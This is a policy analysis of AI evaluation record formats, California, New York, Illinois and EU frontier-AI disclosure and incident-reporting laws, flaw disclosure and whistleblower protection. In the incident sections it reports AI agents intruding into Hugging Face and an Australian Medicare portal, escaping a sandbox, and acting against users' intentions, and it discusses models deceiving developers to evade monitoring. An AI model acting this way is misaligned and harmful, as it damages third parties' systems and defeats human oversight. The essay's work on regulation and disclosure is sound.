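Nobody can compare thousands of models by reading long reports, but a computer can if every result uses the same labels. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has developed a shared format for this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file in JSON, a common text format in which each value has a label. The file records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the results. A separate file can hold the individual questions and answers. The format also records whether higher or lower scores are better, because 0.31 might be a good score on a test of toxic language but a poor one on a test of programming.

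The main benefit of standard forms is that they make conflicting results easier to explain. Meta's older model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the same general knowledge benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers used different software. The coalition's database keeps both scores with the details of each test. Batzner and colleagues also repeated some public tests and compared the answers one by one. On one test, the official record for a model contained only blank answers, which had scored zero, while their run produced real answers and low but non-zero scores.

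By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Contributors can leave fields blank, and often do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public display on top of the database and examined about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When developers and outsiders both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained about 17%. The people and programs that copied results into the database, rather than the original testers, may have caused some of the blanks.

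Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics of forms worry that companies will give vague answers in every field and then treat the completed form as proof that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Forms also take time to complete. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists often duplicate work already done for system cards, and that evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation.

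McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent vague answers by asking narrow questions. For example, they ask about the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how a company developed a test. A company can still lie, but a specific false statement is easier to disprove than a vague one. Reuel and colleagues instead use software to fill in most of the card from existing public sources and show readers what is missing. They score the completeness of each benchmark's documentation from 0 to 1, but give no letter grades, pass marks or rankings. Blank fields lower the score, so a company could still try to raise it.

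The two groups disagree about how much pressure a form should apply. McCaslin and colleagues grade every criterion and consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all of them. Grades give customers and journalists something simple to ask about, but they encourage companies to collect points with as little effort as possible. Neither group has shown that its approach changes what companies publish. Reed and colleagues have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time anyway, so fuller system cards alone would not show that the forms had worked.

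## Laws that fix what is disclosed, to whom, and what may be withheld

A company can ignore a researcher's reporting form, but a law can penalise it for leaving out the same information. Every disclosure law has to settle which companies it covers, what they report, who receives the reports, what the companies may withhold, and what happens if they break the rules. A weak rule on any one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a long list of required facts achieves little if companies can black out any of them without giving a reason.

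The main American laws of this kind come from California, New York and Illinois. They rely heavily on documents that companies publish. The European Union's AI Act covers more companies and requires more detail, but most of it goes to regulators and business customers.

### Three state laws on one pattern

Mission Local reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, left out both requirements when he wrote SB 53, which became law.

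New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, also became narrower. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

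| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Main public documents | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Largely the same | Largely the same |
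| Enforcement | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services, which can also write further rules | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The computing threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, including later rounds of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Any company that trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer"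 and has many more duties.

Outsiders can often find out a company's revenue, but they usually can't count its training operations. In the 2025 transparency index, computing power was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the bill's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can check who is covered.

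SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored these duties would not face the $1 million fine.

### What California companies publish and file

The most important document under SB 53 is the "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company sets the danger level and chooses the safeguards itself, but the law requires it to follow the framework it has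 written.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially changed model, no later than its release. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to follow their framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

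These requirements are much looser than those of the research standards. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous requests in the running example were about biological weapons. The company could probably report in a few sentences that it had tested the model's refusals with an outside firm's help, and that the model refused 98% of the requests. SB 53 does not specifically require it to disclose the number of attempts, the grading rule or a sample question. The company may publish more, and the law encourages it to follow industry best practice.

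The subject matter is also narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control. Critics complain that this leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage (CalMatters, 2025). Companies also don't have to report how often a model gives bad medical advice to individuals.

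Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for submitting the summaries and reports of serious incidents.

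It is hard to know how far to trust these private summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check its account. But it argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves wrong. That record is less of a deterrent when a company expects a problem to stay hidden.

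### The redaction rule

SB 53 lets a company redact the documents it publishes, which means removing passages before publication, but only where this is necessary for one of five purposes:

- protecting the company's trade secrets;
- protecting its cybersecurity;
- protecting public safety;
- protecting the national security of the United States;
- complying with federal or state law.

These cover most of the legitimate reasons for secrecy, and the last includes users' privacy. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits, or protecting test questions from contamination. To withhold test questions, a company would have to argue that they are trade secrets or that publishing them would endanger the public, which is easy for questions about nerve agents but harder for an ordinary programming test.

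A company that redacts something must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. In the running example, the company might black out parts of its account of the 20 failures and add: "We have removed the names of two toxins and one model reply, because they could help someone make a weapon." Readers would then know what kind of information was missing and could judge whether the reason made sense. Redacting without an explanation would normally break the rule, unless the explanation would itself cause the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent, for example by pointing attackers to a weakness the company has not yet fixed.

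This is a better rule than simple permission to withhold confidential information, but it has three gaps. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance. Members of the public can't sue under the act over a redaction they think is unjustified, because only the attorney general can seek penalties. The company also holds the only full copy, and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a cryptographic hash of the original.

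The largest gap is that companies publish summaries, which can omit awkward details without showing that anything is missing. Redactions are visible and must be explained, but a company that described only its most reassuring tests would have redacted nothing. The attorney general could still argue that the summary was incomplete or misleading, but only after learning about the other tests.

SB 53 also allows redactions only in published documents. Martinez sees this as a risk for developers, because their work on frontier models often involves other companies' proprietary information, which they have promised to keep secret. For reports sent to the state, SB 53 instead relies on restricted access and an exemption from public records requests. This is sensible, because a regulator who received the same redacted document as the public couldn't check much more than the public can.

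### Europe's three kinds of reader

The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, whatever its revenue. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Companies that release their models openly are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is in the systemic-risk category.

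The AI Act requires technical documentation, and the Model Documentation Form shows companies how to provide it. The form is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not include the form.

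Each field on the form shows which of three readers it is for: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, or "downstream" companies that build products on the model.

Downstream companies get the information they need to use the model properly and meet their own legal duties. This includes the types and maximum size of the model's inputs and outputs, its licence, its acceptable uses, the software or hardware it needs, and a general description of where its training data came from. If they need more, the code normally gives the developer 14 days to supply it. A hospital software company could tell from this information whether a model could process long patient records, but would not learn how to copy the model.

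The fields for the authorities go further, covering the main design choices, the training process, how the company obtained and filtered its data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. The company prepares this information in advance but hands it over only when the AI Office asks, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a national authority. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Officials who receive the information must by law protect trade secrets and other confidential material. Companies that sign the code keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, twice as long as California requires for redacted text.

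For models with systemic risk, the code's safety chapter adds a framework and a detailed report on each model, both of which go to the AI Office. The company publishes summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The European regulator therefore receives a much fuller account than California requires, but the public may learn less than it would under California's rules.

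Training data is the main exception, because the AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of it. Under the Commission's template, providers report the types of data and their approximate amounts. They name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed material, customers' data or text generated by other AI models. They list the top 10% of internet domains from which they collected material, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. They also describe how they respected copyright owners' requests to opt out and how they removed illegal content.

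The summary is a compromise between copyright owners and developers. A newspaper may learn that a company collected a lot of material from its website, but not which articles the company used. Developers give the size of the dataset only as a broad range. For text, the middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two companies could tick the same box even if one used thousands of times as much data as the other.

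Some companies consider even general descriptions too revealing. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law on training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public.

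*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that companies also resist disclosure because an honest description of their training data may expose them to copyright or privacy claims that cost far more than the penalty for saying nothing. In California, that penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so a company that considered only these costs might well break the disclosure law.

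The EU's penalties are harder to dismiss. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or impose fines until a year later, and models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will use them firmly, or whether the private files it obtains will prove more accurate than public system cards.

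### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic, which had supported the bill, announced its compliance framework before the law took effect. By the summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

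SB 53 may encourage some of this vagueness. Breaking a precise published promise can cost a company up to $1 million, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer phrases like "appropriate safeguards". A company can also legally weaken a promise. It must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification, but no official has to agree with it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

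In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of a breach of California's new AI safety law, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, a level at which its framework called for special protections against deception and sabotage. The company replied that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said that it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model.

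Midas answered that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's independence and should have clarified the wording before the release. OpenAI itself said that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitutes. The law excuses an incorrect statement made reasonably and in good faith, which might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. But the separate duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

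Another dispute concerned which releases need a report. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Google released an updated version of Deep Think without publishing a new risk assessment. Google said that the update ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing assessments applied, and later said that further tests had shown it to be safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic concluded from this that the updated Deep Think had been using the new model all along. If so, the public had a new frontier model for seven days with only its predecessor's test results. SB 53 requires a report for any "substantially modified" model, but leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is large enough.

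State officials have struggled to tell whether companies are complying. At an August 2026 hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports. The hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That attack fell below the law's threshold for a mandatory incident report.

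California's largest case against an AI developer so far uses older laws. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it controlled its experiments. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that its response had been extensive and transparent (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

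The older laws carry smaller fines but offer other remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

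The lawsuit also shows how much a company can withhold from a regulator that already has legal powers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court, and it may have had legal grounds for the redactions. SB 53 would not provide those grounds, because its redaction rule covers only what a company publishes.

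### Whether California can verify what it receives

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted much of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that the law gives the state "no systematic way to verify compliance" and so leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas and Google disputes fit this prediction, since both began when outsiders read public documents closely.

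A more favourable account comes from a November 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, at a time when acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. (Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Cal OES and Anthropic.)

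The parts of this arrangement that rely on trusting companies are much better developed than the parts that check them. SB 53 gives nobody the job of routinely inspecting a company's records or repeating its tests. Singer and colleagues themselves call the law a first step and say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed frameworks should be. More detail would help most in cases like the Midas dispute, where both sides had the same document and disagreed about what it meant.

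Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Until the audits begin in 2028, all three states will depend mainly on what companies choose to write and what outsiders happen to notice.

### Federal testing and the fight over state laws

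At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 provides for a confidential framework for testing frontier models, and critics object to its secrecy. Confidentiality lets government testers examine dangerous replies and unreleased models that no company should describe in public. But outsiders can't tell whether the test was difficult, whether the model did badly, or whether the company fixed the problem. Under SB 53, the public can read a company's account, but no official has to test it. The government could publish a short statement of which version it tested, what it tested for and whether it found serious problems. This would reveal little to an attacker and let readers compare the findings with the company's own claims.

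Congress could pre-empt the state laws, meaning override them with a federal statute on the same subject, which would give companies one set of rules to follow. CSIS describes a framework that would do this as the US government's stated goal. SB 53 already gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and it lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports in place of compliance with the state's own. That option doesn't extend to frameworks or transparency reports, so a federal law that pre-empted those requirements without imposing similar ones would leave the public with less information than it has now.

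Supporters of disclosure disagree about whether California's SB 53 should be the national model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that Congress would make a weak minimum the most that states could require. That concern would be strongest if a federal law copied SB 53 and overrode Illinois's audit requirement.

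The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and its rivals will lapse if they have not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and by then the New York law and most of the Illinois law will have taken effect, on 1 January.

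## Reporting incidents, flaws and employees' concerns

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, and they normally send California a confidential summary of internal risk every three months, so the recipient can tell when one is missing. They have to file an incident report only after something has gone wrong. A regulator who receives none can't tell whether nothing went wrong, the company missed a problem, or it decided that the problem didn't count. The usefulness of incident reporting therefore depends heavily on how the law defines an incident and whether anyone besides the company can report one.

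### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
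- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the last of these categories covers a warning sign. The others require that harm has already happened, so if thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to file a report under SB 53 until someone was hurt. Late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some of the categories to actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

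New York also narrowed its definition. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original bill covered the theft or escape of weights, critical failures of a company's controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An event counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead uses California's four categories, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

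The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A death caused by a model's bad medical advice could count in Europe but not in California, where a single death counts only if it results from tampering with the weights or from loss of control. Among general-purpose models, the EU's reporting duty applies only to those with systemic risk. The act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

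| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | Reasonable belief that it occurred | Awareness of the model's involvement |
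| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Normal recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In the three states, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

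When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. A company in California could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers had decided that the event qualified as one. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes that argument harder, because its 72-hour deadline can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

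A company that reports within 72 hours may not know much yet, so the states require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and let the company amend its report later. Europe's code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Europe's approach is better because it gives the regulator both an early warning and a full explanation.

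### Who sees the reports

The public can't obtain individual reports under any of the three states' public records laws. California officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and other matters. CalMatters reports that the copies legislators receive may be redacted.

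The laws in California, New York and Illinois provide for a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents that officials have reviewed. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Few companies are large enough to train frontier models, so it is hard to give useful detail while keeping them anonymous. If a summary mentions one loss of control without naming the model, that model's customers can't use the information to protect themselves, but a detailed description might identify the company even if it isn't named.

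SB 53's stated reason for this secrecy is that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but a much weaker one once the company has fixed it. The law has no procedure for releasing individual reports later.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases

Two events in 2026 show how little the definitions cover. OpenAI's agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role a few days later. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the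 company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

SB 53 required none of this. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

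The exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that any deception of OpenAI during that test would still be reportable. But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase is material.

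A broader law might have led to a report. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed 2024 bill would have covered the incident, though he has an interest in defending it. New York's original wording might also have covered it, as a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed the vetoed bill, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, proposing that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a break with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules.

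In the other case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a 72-hour deadline could have forced it to report within days. If it found out only in September, the deadline would have started then, and only better monitoring would have led to an earlier report. The American state laws also would not have helped Australia much, because reports under them normally go to state officials, who may pass them to other American authorities but have no duty to warn a foreign government. A rule for incidents like this one would need to require notice to the organisation whose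 system the agent entered, even if that organisation is in another country.

### What OpenAI's published cases can show

OpenAI has since disclosed incidents that no AI safety law required it to report. By 16 October 2026, it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These reports show that such incidents happen repeatedly, and other developers can use them to check whether their own systems have the same weaknesses.

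The count of 19 incidents can't show how often they happen. Nineteen in 10,000 agent runs would be alarming, while 19 in a billion might mean that the agents are very reliable or that OpenAI rarely notices problems. The count also doesn't show why the incidents are concentrated in May and June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those records more thoroughly. Readers can't use the count to compare companies either, because a developer that publishes nothing would look better than OpenAI even if it had more incidents.

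Readers also can't assume that a voluntary series of incident reports is complete. Mission Local reports that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May involving a German website. Independent discoveries like this one can help estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose outsiders found ten incidents, and five of them were among the company's 19. The company would seem to have published about half of its incidents, which suggests a total of around 38. This estimate assumes that each list is equally likely to include any incident, but in practice outsiders mostly find the ones that affect other people's systems.

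METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR expects full investigations to take weeks or months but thinks that narrower early ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

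### Flaws found by outside researchers

Outside researchers can report a problem without waiting for the company to admit it. They usually find flaws (weaknesses that could cause harm) rather than incidents, where something has already gone wrong. Software security has an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw (often 90 days) and then publishes the finding.

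The procedure has already worked for AI. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* about 90 days later.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-to-one arrangements of this kind are not enough for AI, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others too. A researcher who warns only one developer leaves the others exposed when the details become public. The paper proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to every company affected by a flaw.

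Researchers who test AI systems for flaws also risk losing their accounts or being sued, because many companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of requests that a safety test requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension.

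One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. The 2024 proposal partly addresses this by letting independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers before they get protected accounts. That would exclude most impostors, but it might also exclude capable people without an institution behind them. A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies, so it offers little protection to a researcher whose test reaches a third party's system.

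Members of the public can also send confidential incident reports to the state, through the same Cal OES portal that developers use. SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. The narrow definition of an incident applies to both, so a dangerous flaw that a researcher discovers before anyone gets hurt usually won't qualify.

### Employees as a source

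An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company ran ten tests and published the best four. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, but must not share a report with a director it accuses.

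The protection is strong, but it covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the unpublished tests would probably not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors from coverage, according to the State Assembly's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaints that the changes weakened the safeguards they had sought.

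SB 53 protects an employee's disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to a journalist. Illinois has similar rules against retaliation, as Levi and colleagues explain, while New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

European protection is broader. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act on their report in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

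There is little evidence yet of how much people use these channels. California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymised yearly totals for the Legislature and governor in January 2027, which will be the state's first official figures. Employees have been willing to speak in public. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety in September. But an open letter can express alarm without revealing anything confidential, so it cannot replace a protected report about a particular test or incident.

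### Would a broader definition flood regulators?

The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. The worry is reasonable, because if a company's agents performed a million tasks a day and departed from their instructions in one of every 10,000, a rule covering every departure would require 100 reports a day.

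Data protection offers an example of over-reporting. In May 2018, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data. Companies afraid of fines had a reason to report anything doubtful. That September, James Dipple-Johnstone, Britain's deputy information commissioner, said that his office's breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third concerned breaches that did not need reporting.

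Aviation handles far more reports by separating accidents from near misses. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report less serious problems to a voluntary system run by NASA, which receives about 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts screen the reports, remove identifying details and publish many of them in a searchable database. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

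AI regulators could copy this division. Companies would report thefts of weights, escapes from test environments and intrusions into other people's systems within days, whether or not anyone was hurt, and send monthly totals of minor misbehaviour with a few examples. Judging by METR's 44 cases from four companies, a small office could probably read each serious report, although the number would rise as companies run more agents. According to Singer and colleagues, one of the main choices California still has to make is how to sort incident information.

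The comparison with aviation is weakest on who reports. NASA receives reports from individual pilots and controllers, who can protect themselves by reporting and whose employers can't stop them. SB 53 relies mainly on companies to report, and they may face lawsuits over what they admit. A closer equivalent would let any engineer at an AI company, including the many whom SB 53 does not count as covered employees, report a near miss confidentially to a body that cannot fine anyone.

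## Keeping test questions secret while comparing results

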